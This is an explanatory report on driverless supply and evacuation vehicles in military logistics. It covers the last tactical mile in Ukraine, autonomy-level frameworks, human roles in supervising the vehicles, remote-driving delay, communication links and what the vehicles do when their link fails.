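# Autonomous ground vehicles in military logistics: operator training, human control and doctrine

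## What driverless supply vehicles do and why armies want them

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle that works with no driver on board. Armies use some UGVs to dispose of bombs and arm others with machine guns, but most of the work is transport. Supply UGVs take ammunition, food, water and batteries toward the troops who need them and bring wounded soldiers back. A person may steer the vehicle over a communications link, or it may repeat the path of a crewed truck or find its own way to a point on a map. Ukraine is the heaviest user. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports more than 100,000 front-line missions there by August 2026. The US Army has run trials for years and is still choosing what to buy.

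### From the depot to the dugout

Military supplies travel in stages, and the vehicles generally get smaller along the way. *Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a study for the US Army, describes a planning case for Iraq in which a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers burns some 6,850 gallons of fuel a day. Contractors drive the fuel out of Kuwait in 8,000-gallon tankers. It then travels two legs in 5,000-gallon trucks to the brigade support battalion, the unit that provides the brigade with supplies, repairs and medical support. Soldiers drive it the last 25 miles to the consuming unit in 2,500-gallon trucks.

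*The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) gives the Army's names and distances for these stages. Line haul is the long trip from a port or staging base to the division's support area. Local haul runs from there to the brigade's support area and on to two posts belonging to the fighting battalions, the field trains (4 to 12 km behind the troops in contact) and the combat trains (1 to 4 km behind them). Small Wars Journal (2025) places the combat trains further back, at 5 to 10 km, and raises the question of whether the usual delivery methods still suffice when the enemy can watch the battlefield in real time.

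The US Army calls the ground beyond those posts, between support units and the front line, the "last tactical mile". DefenseScoop's *Army wants unmanned ground vehicle for 'last tactical mile'* (2026) reported on an April 2026 notice to industry in which Army officials used the term for ground where everything moves "under the greatest threat from enemy observation and fires". The "mile" is figurative, and the equivalent routes in Ukraine now run 15 to 20 km, sometimes more.

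Bidochko describes how a load crosses that ground without robots. Large trucks unload at a distribution point in the rear. Pickups, then quad bikes or motorcycles, take the goods forward, and soldiers carry them the last stretch. Each transfer cuts the amount that can move at once and gives Russian reconnaissance another pattern to notice. Soldiers can carry the least, about 20 kg each on average, according to a Ukrainian brigade's figure in Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade revolutionizes logistics* (2025). Wounded soldiers make the same journey in reverse. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 km to reach or leave their positions.

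### Roadside bombs and the first driverless trucks

American interest in driverless supply began with the long supply roads of Iraq and Afghanistan, where insurgents buried bombs along the routes that convoys had to use. Eady and colleagues counted soldiers and civilians killed or wounded on resupply convoys from 2003 to 2007, and their yearly figures add up to 2,858 in Iraq and 188 in Afghanistan. Resupply accounted for roughly a tenth of all Army casualties. For 2007, they calculated one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan and one for roughly every 38 in Iraq.

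Those ratios are rough. The Army did not record how many convoys it ran, so the study estimated the number from fuel sales and truck capacity. It assigned half of all resupply casualties to fuel because fuel made up about half the volume. The counts also do not separate roadside bombs from gunfire or other attacks. Army leaders themselves drew the connection to bombs. Breaking Defense (2018) reported that Mark Esper, then Army Secretary, recalled the run from Kuwait to Baghdad as one of the most dangerous duties of the war when he spoke about self-driving trucks.

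The first remedy was armour. According to Tadjdeh (2022), in *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*, the military spent billions on mine-resistant vehicles and began its work on driverless convoys at the same time. Armour is heavy, and Eady and colleagues pointed out that the mine-resistant vehicles burned much more fuel than the ones they replaced, so they needed more fuel convoys. Taking the crew out of the truck avoids this problem.

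Estimates of how many people driverless trucks protect differ. C4ISRNET (2018) calculated that automating seven trucks frees 14 to 21 soldiers, counting a driver and one or two escorts per truck. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) compared whole convoys and found more modest benefits from the nearer-term designs. Compared with current practice, 37 percent fewer soldiers were at risk with soldiers in the lead truck only, 28 percent fewer with a soldier also kept in each following truck to watch the automation, and 78 percent fewer with no one in any vehicle. Escorts probably explain part of the shortfall. The 2009 planning convoy has sixteen supply trucks and four gun trucks, and the sixteen soldiers in the gun trucks stay on the road even if every supply truck drives itself. Johnson and colleagues expected some of the freed drivers to crew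 escort vehicles and wrote that the technology was not meant to shrink truck companies.

Little of this early work reached the troops. The best-known forerunner was the MULE, a 2.5-ton six-wheeled robot in the Army's Future Combat Systems modernisation programme. Its transport version would have carried 1,900 to 2,400 pounds behind infantry on foot, but the Army cancelled that version in December 2009 and the last remaining version in July 2011. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* reported that the later convoy-truck programme also wound down, with the experimental trucks going back to soldiers.

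### Drones and the last stretch

The war in Ukraine has shifted the worst danger for supply convoys from the road to the final approach to the front. A convoy can sometimes find a roadside bomb or go around it, but operators can use a drone to search for the convoy. Both armies keep cameras in the air over the front almost continuously and attack what they see with artillery or first-person-view drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Small drones now cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent.

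Soldiers call the strip near the front where drones threaten anyone who moves the kill zone. In NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), an officer of Ukraine's 59th Brigade described a group of soldiers who needed four hours to walk one kilometre there because they had to hide every time they heard a drone. Darkness made it worse, since thermal cameras pick out body heat. Tanks and armoured carriers are even easier to spot, and the analyst Rob Lee told NPR that it had become very difficult to bring vehicles near the front.

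Estimates of the zone's depth differ by sector and by month, but they have tended to grow. In February 2026, DW's *How Ukraine's war effort against Russia has evolved* (2026) put it at up to 20 km. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* later quoted a Ukrainian corps commander who put it at 20 to 25 km on each side of the line and expected 30 km by the end of the year. NPR's figure in October was 10 to 20 miles, or 16 to 32 km. At any of these depths, the American distances above would place both the field trains and the combat trains inside the kill zone. Russian forces have also been stepping up air attacks on targets as far as 100 to 120 km back, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), which is a reason to want driverless trucks on the longer hauls as well.

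Drones also change what troops need, because units respond by scattering into small groups and digging in. Lee counts fewer than ten Ukrainian soldiers per mile in many places, hundreds of yards apart. These units need more batteries, jamming equipment and building material than before, and someone has to deliver these supplies to many small positions. Some of those positions take three days to reach on foot, according to Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine’s front now*.

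The crossing is still dangerous when a robot makes it, but a failed trip loses a machine instead of soldiers. Mines, drones, bad ground and lost signals destroy robots all the time, and Bidochko cites a manufacturer's account of one brigade that was losing two to five a day. Commanders can keep sending robots on missions where they would not keep sending people. In one case, a Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The enemy destroyed the first six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64 km trip.

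The number of lives this saves across an army is much harder to estimate. A 2024 Ukrainian General Staff model estimated that robots could cut losses by up to 30 percent in the units they support. Bidochko cautions that this estimate applies to a war with a static front, repeated routes and a shortage of soldiers. An army fighting far from home would have to bring its own spare parts and repair teams.

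### Three sizes of vehicle

Heavy trucks with self-driving kits suit line haul and local haul. The kit adds radar, laser range-finders and software to a truck the army already owns. Even the smallest tanker in the 2009 planning case, at 2,500 gallons, carries roughly eight tons of fuel. Convoys in that case average 35 mph, on legs of up to 250 miles each way. No small robot comes close to that. In *Let's Make Innovative Ideas*, James (2026), a US Army captain, argues for buying cheap robots but concedes that crewed trucks remain the most efficient method in reasonably secure rear areas.

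Mid-sized vehicles are off-road carriers about the size of a buggy. ULTRA, from the Seattle company Overland AI, carries up to 1,000 pounds, has a top speed of 35 mph, and can travel about 100 miles at 20 mph, depending on the ground. US paratroopers tested it in the country of Georgia in July 2025 by hauling ammunition for 60 mm and 120 mm mortars, according to Army Times' *Paratroopers test autonomous vehicle with AI for mortar resupply*. A vehicle like this can start well behind the front and carry supplies most of the way forward without transferring them to another vehicle.

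Small tracked or wheeled robots do most of Ukraine's last-mile work. By James's figures, the Ukrainian Vepr carries up to 600 pounds (about 270 kg) and costs roughly $8,000 to $20,000. That is the load of thirteen soldiers on foot. James calculates that 600 pounds is 28 cases of rations, enough to feed an airborne infantry company for a day, or about 66 gallons of water, enough for only half a day. Supplying the company with food and water for one day would therefore take three trips.

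These machines are slow. Bidochko gives typical speeds of up to 15 km/h, and real missions can be much slower. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called Bizon went to collect a casualty about 12 km away, on a route that commanders considered too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip took 12 hours, an average of about 2 km/h. A drone hit the robot and it lost contact for a while, but the wounded soldier survived.

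A ground robot's small size is useful near the front. A Ukrainian quoted by the Kyiv Post said that a ground robot raises less dust than a car, is easier to camouflage and, with an electric motor, makes less noise. It can also drive up to the entrance of most positions, while a pickup may have to stop dozens of metres short, leaving soldiers to cross the gap in the open.

The classes partly overlap. The US Army's Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport follows infantry on foot, yet it carries 2,000 pounds, and early models cost around $100,000 each. Aircraft also deliver supplies over the last stretch, and heavy drones bring in almost all the food, water and ammunition for some Ukrainian positions. James argues that comparable cargo drones in US trials cost more than a ground robot, at $82,000 to $110,000 for a payload of 220 to 440 pounds, and are easier for air defences to shoot down.

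The American military has shifted toward buying smaller supply vehicles. The April 2026 notice described a vehicle that could supply an infantry platoon or company headquarters, navigate without GPS and carry at least two casualties. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that the Army picked six companies in August to build prototypes, which a unit is due to assess in early 2027. A separate project for medium-sized supply vehicles has five companies, according to *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT* (Molinelli, 2026). *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026), published in December, describes plans for cold-weather experiments in Minnesota.

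### The people around an empty vehicle

Unmanned supply vehicles still need people to load, steer, unload and recover them. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes a Ukrainian supply run in which mechanics load the robot onto a trailer in the evening and tape a tarpaulin over it, and an operator dozens of kilometres from the front steers it through a camera feed. CEPA, a Washington research institute, described a run in which one man drove the robot while a second navigated. The robot reached the front in under an hour, and soldiers hurried out of a dugout to unload it. On the way back, the team found another of its robots broken down on the road and sent a recovery vehicle for it.

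The rest of this report refers to four jobs. The operator drives the vehicle or monitors it as it drives itself. The mechanic keeps it running and recovers it when it fails. The unit leader chooses the load, route and time. The commander decides whether the delivery is worth the risk, including to whoever leaves the dugout to meet the vehicle. In a small team, one person may do two of these jobs.

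Under the US plan, the infantry would own the last-mile vehicle, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Seeks Unmanned Ground Vehicle for “Last Tactical Mile”*. A platoon or company whose main job is fighting would then have a supply vehicle that doubles as an ambulance. Its soldiers would have to learn to drive, load and repair the vehicle, and its leaders would have to learn when to send it. Someone must also decide which choices the software may make alone and which require a person, especially when the vehicle is carrying a casualty. The Army's doctrine, its official written guidance on how units organise, fight and supply themselves, must specify who controls the vehicle, who repairs it and who is responsible for what it does.

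## Levels of autonomy: which driving decisions the machine takes

An army has to know which decisions a driverless truck makes before it can settle who is responsible for the truck. The word "autonomous" does little to identify those decisions. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published by War on the Rocks, the defence analyst Paul Scharre defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, a definition that covers both toasters and landmines. Scharre concludes that calling a machine autonomous means nothing until the speaker names the task.

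*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares a precision-guided munition, which flies to its target by itself but does not pick it, with a Samsung sentry gun, which detects targets by itself but needs people to move and fire it. It makes little sense to ask which is more autonomous, because they automate different tasks. Supply vehicles also differ in which tasks they automate.

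### Who decides what on a supply run

The table below splits a supply run into six functions. It describes typical arrangements, and individual products differ.

| Function | Remote driving | Leader-follower | Waypoint driving | Supervised self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the mission | Commander or unit leader | Commander or unit leader | Commander or unit leader | Commander or unit leader |
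| Planning the route | Operator and unit leader | Convoy commander and lead crew | A person sets the points; software finds the path between them | A person sets the destination; software proposes a route |
| Steering and speed | Operator | Driver in the lead truck, software in the rest | Software | Software, unless the supervisor takes over |
| Avoiding obstacles | Operator, through the cameras | Lead driver picks the path; software in the followers brakes if something gets in the way | Software | Software; the supervisor helps if it gets stuck |
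| Reacting to attack | Operator | Lead crew and escorts | Operator, if anyone is watching | Supervisor |
| Deciding to abort | Operator or unit leader | Convoy commander | Operator or unit leader | Supervisor or unit leader |

The last two columns overlap because waypoint driving describes how a person instructs the vehicle, while supervision describes whether someone watches it carry out those instructions. A vehicle that drives between waypoints while a soldier watches belongs in both columns.

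Most of the decisions that software makes are in the middle rows of the table. People choose the mission in every column and make nearly all the decisions about attacks and aborted runs. Software that can steer around a tree may not recognise a drone overhead as a reason to hide. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) expect the human role to move from control toward command as robots become more autonomous. In this table, that would mean people giving up the middle rows and keeping the top one.

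All of this assumes a working link. When the link to an uncrewed vehicle fails, the vehicle stops, waits, returns or carries on, depending on which lost-link behaviour someone set beforehand.

### The main scales

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) defines ten levels at which a person and a computer can share decisions in the remote operation of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects one that the person may still ignore. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 the computer acts by itself. At level 7 it always reports to the person afterwards, at level 8 it reports only when asked, and at level 9 it reports only what it judges worth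 reporting. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

If a supply robot operating at level 5 reaches a broken bridge, it proposes a detour and waits for the operator's approval. At level 6, it announces the detour and takes it unless the operator objects. The driving is the same at both levels, but if the operator is distracted and doesn't respond, the level 5 robot stays at the bridge while the level 6 robot takes the detour.

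Car makers use SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International with levels from 0 to 5. It grades who drives and who has to cope when the automation fails:

- **Level 0:** a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or a brief emergency intervention.
- **Level 1:** the system controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the system controls both, while a person watches the road.
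- **Level 3:** the system drives under set conditions, but a person must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the system drives under set conditions and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong.
- **Level 5:** the system can drive anywhere a competent human driver could.

The "set conditions" are the terrain, weather, speed, light and traffic for which someone has approved the system. A vehicle with no one aboard is still at Level 0, meaning it has no driving automation, if a soldier in a bunker does all the steering and braking over a video link.

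The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a third scale, which scores the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment as well as independence from people. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) argues that independence is a poor measure by itself, giving the example of a washing machine, which completes its cycle without human help but which nobody considers highly autonomous. According to NIST, work on ALFUS began in 2003, when several US agencies already had their own competing levels. The first programme it supported was Future Combat Systems, which included the cancelled MULE.

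Each ALFUS score runs from 0 to 10. For human independence, 0 means remote control. At 1, a person supplies waypoints and spends 66 to 95 percent of the time interacting with the machine. At 4, the person approves decisions and interacts with it 36 to 65 percent of the time. At 7, the person sets strategic goals and interacts with it 6 to 35 percent of the time. At 10, interaction time approaches zero.

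These bands are hard to apply because it is unclear whether monitoring counts as interaction. Huang and colleagues list monitoring time as one possible component. If a soldier monitors a self-driving carrier for a whole trip, the carrier would score at the bottom of the scale if monitoring counts, but could score near the top if only commands do.

The ALFUS group thought that averaging the three scores into a single number was too simple. It gives three sets of scores for mission, environment and independence with the same average: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. The second could describe a simple errand that the vehicle runs almost alone, and the third a complicated job on easy ground, so a supply officer would not treat the two vehicles as interchangeable. The environment score also depends on the vehicle, since a large one may cross a ditch that stops a small one, and a small one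 may fit a bridge that is too narrow for a large one.

The loop labels are the most common in public debate, but they are much cruder. In Scharre's explanation, a person is "in the loop" if the machine performs a function for a while and then waits for human input before continuing. A person is "on the loop" if the machine works by itself while someone monitors it and can intervene. If nobody can intervene, people are "out of the loop", and many writers call the machine fully autonomous. The labels don't measure how intelligent the machine is, since a landmine is out of the loop while a very sophisticated robot may need human approval at every step.

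### Why one level misleads

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report by a Defense Science Board panel of Pentagon advisers, bluntly criticizes grading autonomy by level. One section is headed "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The panel had seen the armed services, and even groups within a single service, spend time and money on rival definitions, and the board recommended that they give up the effort.

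According to the paper, planners misread Sheridan. He offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given moment in a mission, but planners treated it as a series of stages in vehicle development. They assumed that a vehicle stays at one level, that a level covers a whole task, and that each higher level is the next engineering milestone. But a mission contains many functions, several of them running at once, and any of them can pass from person to computer and back. For example, a supply robot may be steering itself while its operator works out a detour, and a minute later the operator may be steering while the software looks for a new route.

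The panel thought this mistake caused practical problems. Developers trying to reach the next level concentrate on the machine and neglect the displays and controls that let people check what it is doing. When something unexpected happens, the army adds people to deal with it. The panel cited military drones as an example of automation that needed more staff than planned. Planners had expected to run 20 continuous patrols, but commanders came to want 85, and a single patrol could need 170 people to support it. This example only loosely supports the argument about levels, since a sudden rise in demand would strain any system.

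Instead of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed asking three questions about each design: who in the chain of command is making the decision, what phase the mission has reached, and what the design gives up for more automation. For example, a vehicle that follows its plan very efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer works. These questions are useful to an engineer, but less so to an instructor who has to write a course or a safety officer who has to approve or refuse a vehicle for a particular road.

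The main reply to the panel is that training and safety approval need categories, even imperfect ones. roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page on robotics, notes that different rules may apply to systems at different levels and that planners sometimes need to forecast what a system can do. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, report that more autonomy reduces the operator's work, but that the benefit depends heavily on the operator's training and experience. An army needs some way to classify the operator's job before it can match the training to it. Huang and colleagues make a similar case for safety. They hypothesize, without testing it, that risk grows with the gap between what a mission demands and what the vehicle can do, and finding that gap means scoring both.

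The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the panel objects to a label for the whole vehicle, while an instructor or safety officer can work with a label for one function, under stated operating conditions, for as long as that mode is running. SAE J3016 already works roughly this way, since its levels apply to the driving feature in use and one car can have features at several levels. ALFUS distinguishes a vehicle's nominal level from its level at a given moment, though its developers had not decided how to handle the difference.

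### One carrier, three classifications

A hypothetical buggy-sized carrier is loaded with mortar ammunition. Its software can drive it, and a soldier follows the trip on a screen and can stop the vehicle.

On a mapped road inside the base, the carrier steers, brakes for pedestrians and reports its position. The soldier is on the loop. Steering is at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the computer acts and then tells the soldier what it did. Choosing the mission is still at level 1 on that scale, because the unit leader does that alone. On the SAE scale, the carrier is at Level 4 if it can stop itself safely after a fault, and at Level 3 if it relies on the soldier to take over. On ALFUS, it scores low for environmental complexity and, if watching does not count as human involvement, high for independence from humans.

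Beyond the base, the road becomes a forest track. The software cannot reliably tell a bush from a tree stump, so the carrier halts at each doubtful object and sends the soldier a picture with a suggested path. The soldier approves the path or draws another one. The soldier is therefore in the loop, and the steering decision is at level 5. The ALFUS score for independence drops to about 4, and the environment score rises. SAE J3016 covers road vehicles and has no level for this kind of driving. Although the software is the same as on the base road, a rating made there would badly overestimate the carrier's autonomy on the track.

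When jamming cuts the link, the carrier follows its lost-link setting. If that setting is to carry on, it drives through the trees with nobody able to intervene. By the usual definition it has just become fully autonomous, although it still cannot tell a bush from a stump and can no longer get the soldier's help. Sheridan and Verplank's top levels fit this case badly, because they depend on what the computer chooses to report, and this one cannot report anything. If the setting is to stop, the carrier sits between the trees, and ALFUS would give it a nearly perfect score for independence based on its share of operator time, which is the same problem as with the washing machine. Whether the carrier drives on or stops, a person made the important decision before departure by choosing the setting.

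### How much autonomy is in the field

Most of Ukraine's ground robots belong in the first column of the table. RAND's April 2026 commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* describes uncrewed ground vehicles as still mostly remotely operated, with an operator who needs a constant link. Any autonomous functions tend to be specific jobs, such as highlighting enemy positions, and usually don't include driving. Putting enough computing power on board to handle a battlefield makes the robot more expensive and complex, while doing the computing elsewhere makes it dependent on the link again. Bidochko credits the software with slightly more, writing that most of the systems people call autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, while operators keep the important decisions.

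The most often cited figure for how much combat technology is truly autonomous is an industry estimate. The chief executive of the Ukrainian company Ark Robotics, who uses the pseudonym Achi for security, puts it at no more than 1 percent of the systems used, according to Bidochko. In Business Insider's *Ukrainian robotics company says autonomy in defense is overhyped* (2025), he said that defence forces "want a hundred percent reliability and the AI is just not there." Business Insider reported that more than 20 Ukrainian brigades use his company's robots, and that the company is developing software to coordinate thousands of drones and ground robots, which he does not claim is fully autonomous.

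The 1 percent figure is best read as "very few", because it is one executive's impression of the front and covers aircraft as well as ground vehicles. It also depends on what "truly autonomous" means. The Kyiv Independent notes that people in Ukrainian weapons circles often use "AI" and "autonomy" interchangeably, and a robot that follows a preset path with no one steering might count as autonomous for one person and not for another. Achi's company sells autonomy, so he has little obvious reason to understate how much of it already exists, although a low figure could also help him by suggesting a large market for his product.

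Aircraft are probably ahead of ground vehicles in autonomy. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration but finds significant progress in partial autonomy, particularly in the air. Bidochko lists the current priorities for ground robots as navigating without GPS, recognising hazards and possible threats, and continuing or returning after the link fails. The last two would give software a part in reacting to attack and deciding to abort, tasks that people still do almost entirely themselves.

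## Remote driving and the communications link

The driver of a Ukrainian ground robot usually sits in a basement or dugout and steers by watching a screen. This keeps a person in charge of nearly every decision on a supply run, but only while the link carries images from the vehicle and commands to it.

### The control loop

When a remotely driven carrier approaches a shell crater, its camera films the crater, and an onboard computer compresses the video and sends it over the link. A second computer decodes the video and shows it on the operator's screen. The operator notices the crater, decides which way to go and moves the stick. The command then travels back over the link, and the motors respond.

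Every step takes time, so both the video the operator sees and the commands the vehicle follows are slightly out of date. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, a 2026 simulation study, measured a median delay of about 62 milliseconds for video and 8 to 10 milliseconds for commands before its researchers added any extra delay. That is close to a best case, and front-line links are usually worse.

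Raw high-definition video at 30 frames a second needs about 1,500 megabits per second. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician writing for the Modern War Institute, reports that terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian units rely on, often provide as little as 10 megabits per second. The video therefore has to be compressed so heavily that it loses detail, which the driver may need to tell a puddle from a hole.

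Even a sharp video image is flat, which makes it hard for a remote driver to judge the shape of the ground. In Afghanistan in 2013, Rivero once took nearly forty minutes to drive a small Talon robot down a shallow ravine toward a suspected bomb. None of the robot's four cameras showed what its tracks were about to hit. Every few metres Rivero stopped and switched between the cameras to try to work out the terrain, while the rest of the team waited in the open.

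### What delay does to driving

At 15 km/h, roughly the typical top speed of Ukrainian robots, a vehicle covers 4.2 metres a second. If the link and the computers delay a correction by half a second in total, the vehicle travels about 2 metres before the correction reaches it. If the operator also needs a second to notice a crater and react, the vehicle travels another 4 metres, plus its braking distance. At 29 km/h, the top speed of a robot in one of the rescues described below, the half-second delay alone adds 4 metres.

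Experiments suggest that people start to struggle at delays well below half a second. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), volunteers drove a mobile robot under increasing delays. Their speed and accuracy first dropped by a statistically significant amount between 200 and 300 milliseconds, and performance kept getting worse at longer delays. Judging by the published statistics, only ten people took part, so the threshold is approximate.

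*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes tests in which a real vehicle had to reach a set speed and then stop inside its lane. As delay and speed rose, the unaided operator ended up outside the lane. When software on the vehicle worked out a path from the operator's chosen heading and speed, the wheels stayed at least 20 cm inside the line in every condition. Each result averages only three trials. The software helped by taking over some of the steering, so the vehicle was no longer driven purely by remote control.

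Other drivers have coped better with delay. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people drove real cars through a slalom while wearing headsets that delayed their view, and compensated by changing how they drove. Helicopter pilots in another experiment performed worse when either the picture or the controls were delayed, and longer delays made them sicker.

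These findings are consistent if drivers compensate for delay mainly by slowing down, which they can't do when the test fixes the speed. In *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022), researchers asked nine young drivers to finish as fast as possible and discarded any run that averaged under 18 km/h. Most Ukrainian supply robots couldn't average that speed even in good conditions. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how often delay alone makes a slow robot crash. But near the front, slowing down to compensate for delay keeps the robot in view of drones for longer.

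### Four kinds of link

According to Bidochko, Ukrainian units switch among radio, Starlink, fibre-optic cable and aerial relays depending on distance, terrain and jamming. The table compares them in general terms.

| Link | Range | Delay | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | A few kilometres near the ground | Very short | Hills, buildings and ditches block it; the enemy can jam it |
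| Satellite | Almost anywhere with a clear view of the sky | Tens of milliseconds from low orbit, far more from high orbit | Limited upload capacity, jamming, dependence on the provider |
| Fibre-optic cable | The length of the cable | Very short | Snags and breaks; other vehicles and explosions can cut it |
| Aerial relay | Well beyond direct radio, depending on the relay's height | Short, with a little added at the relay | Weather, battery life, jamming and enemy fire |

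Distance adds very little delay on the ground. A signal crosses 40 km of fibre in about a fifth of a millisecond, so most of the delay comes from processing and busy networks. But a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a high-orbit satellite and back down, and the control loop requires that trip twice, once for the picture and once for the command. This takes up the whole half-second, leaving no time for processing. Starlink's satellites avoid this problem by orbiting much lower.

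Radio is the simplest choice, but many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of only 2 to 5 km, well short of today's routes through the kill zone. Because a robot is close to the ground, even small obstacles can block the signal. Rivero recalls that the team's missions failed most often because they lost line of sight around buildings and ditches. A drone overhead can relay the signal over those obstacles, but the crew then has to keep two machines working.

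Satellites have let operators move much further back. In *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, Indyukhova (2026) reports watching a night delivery in the Kharkiv region in which the pilot sat 40 km from the robot. A second crew flew an escort drone above it from another post. The commander said the whole operation could be run from anywhere in the world.

Starlink can struggle to carry a ground robot's video even without interference. A home user mostly downloads, while a robot has to upload video continuously, and Bidochko notes that the upload capacity is frequently too small. Since mid-2026 Russia has also been jamming the frequencies that Starlink terminals use. The jamming mainly targets drones flying deep behind the front, but it also affects ground robots on the same frequencies. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) adds that Ukraine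 depends heavily on a single satellite provider, and recommends mixing several kinds of link and planning for poor connections as the normal state.

Radio jamming does not affect a fibre-optic link, because the signal travels through a cable. Fibre suits short runs on known routes better than long evacuations, since a ground robot lays its cable over the stumps and wreckage it drives around and may cross the cable on the way back.

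### When the link fails

Stopping is the easiest of the four lost-link behaviours to build and the safest for anyone nearby. The operator also knows roughly where to look for the vehicle. But a robot parked on an open road is an easy target. On the night Indyukhova describes, the robot halted halfway because the crew had spotted a Russian drone, and about an hour later an attack set its cargo on fire. The link hadn't failed in that case, but a robot that stops after losing contact is just as exposed.

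A stranded robot can also expose people to the danger it was meant to spare them. Militarnyi's *After 275 Days on Position, Soldier Evacuated from Vovchansk by Ground Drone* describes an evacuation robot that got stuck in a snow-covered crater. Soldiers from a nearby mortar position came out and pushed it free.

A vehicle that waits after losing the signal stays still until the signal returns, though it may switch to another behaviour after a set time. This works well for short gaps, such as when a relay drone leaves to change its battery. If jamming lasts for hours, the vehicle's battery drains, and a casualty on board may die because of the delay.

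A robot set to return when it loses its link has to know where it is, and jamming often blocks GPS as well as the link. It may meet a crater or mine that wasn't there an hour earlier, and an enemy drone can follow it back to the crew. "Return" can also mean going back to either the launch point or the last place with a good signal. If a robot is driving a casualty away from the front, that place may be behind it, so backtracking there would carry the casualty toward the enemy, while heading for the launch point would not.

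A robot that keeps driving after losing its link has the best chance of crossing a narrow jammed strip and finishing the delivery. This option also relies most on the software, because nobody can stop the robot if a soldier steps into its path or the enemy has captured its destination. With current software, continuing is risky on rough ground.

A unit could reasonably choose different settings for different legs, such as carrying on when the vehicle is carrying water but heading for the launch point when it is carrying a casualty. Published accounts of Ukrainian missions rarely mention the setting, so it's hard to know how the four compare in practice. Engineers are also trying to make the choice unnecessary. Bidochko cites the Kyiv School of Economics Institute, which lists automatic switching between channels among its near-term priorities.

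### Hours at the controls

A 40 km round trip at a steady 15 km/h would take about 2.7 hours of continuous attention, but actual runs tend to take longer. The Lowy Institute quotes a Ukrainian soldier whose unit sent one robot on 18 trips in a month and logged 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per trip.

Evacuations can be much harder on operators. Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire* follows a crew of the 57th Brigade near Vovchansk through a run of almost 12 hours, in which one robot delivered food and brought back a wounded soldier. The battalion commander said an evacuation can take 15 to 20 hours, not counting preparation. The operators also do much of the preparation, because the unit is short of people. Some are on their feet for nearly two days with two or three hours of sleep.

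A planned 10 km route can easily become 20 km once the operator has steered around craters and wrecks. Crews like to go out in snow, rain and fog because these keep Russian drones away, but the same weather obscures the robot's camera view. The commander described nights with less than a metre of visibility, when the crew huddled over phones and tablets and tried to recognise individual bushes. Another operator said that when they lose GPS, "we move blind", relying on a map and reconnaissance.

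The delay experiments above last only minutes and use rested volunteers, so they don't test the effects of long shifts or fatigue. A tired operator probably reacts more slowly, which adds to the delay in the control loop just as a bad link does.

### Two evacuations

The 12-hour Bizon mission near Pokrovsk, about 12 km each way, was to evacuate a paratrooper who had lost part of a leg to a mine. Two brigades worked together on it, and the robot carried an enclosed capsule for him to lie in.

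ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026), which retells the brigade's account, reports that the robot carried the soldier only part of the way. The crew had been talking to him through an intercom in the capsule, but it went silent after a first-person-view drone hit the robot. They slowly lost hope that he had got out. Despite his injured leg, he had jumped out and reached a position of the neighbouring brigade, and the robot's pilot called the commander with the news. Other soldiers completed the evacuation to a medical post.

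The robot did the most important part by reaching the wounded man and starting to move him out, but the mission also depended on his own strength and on soldiers nearby. An unconscious casualty would probably have died in the capsule or waited there for help. The average speed of 2 km/h implied by the 12 hours is also doubtful, because ArmyInform gives no duration and doesn't say whether the damaged robot finished the route.

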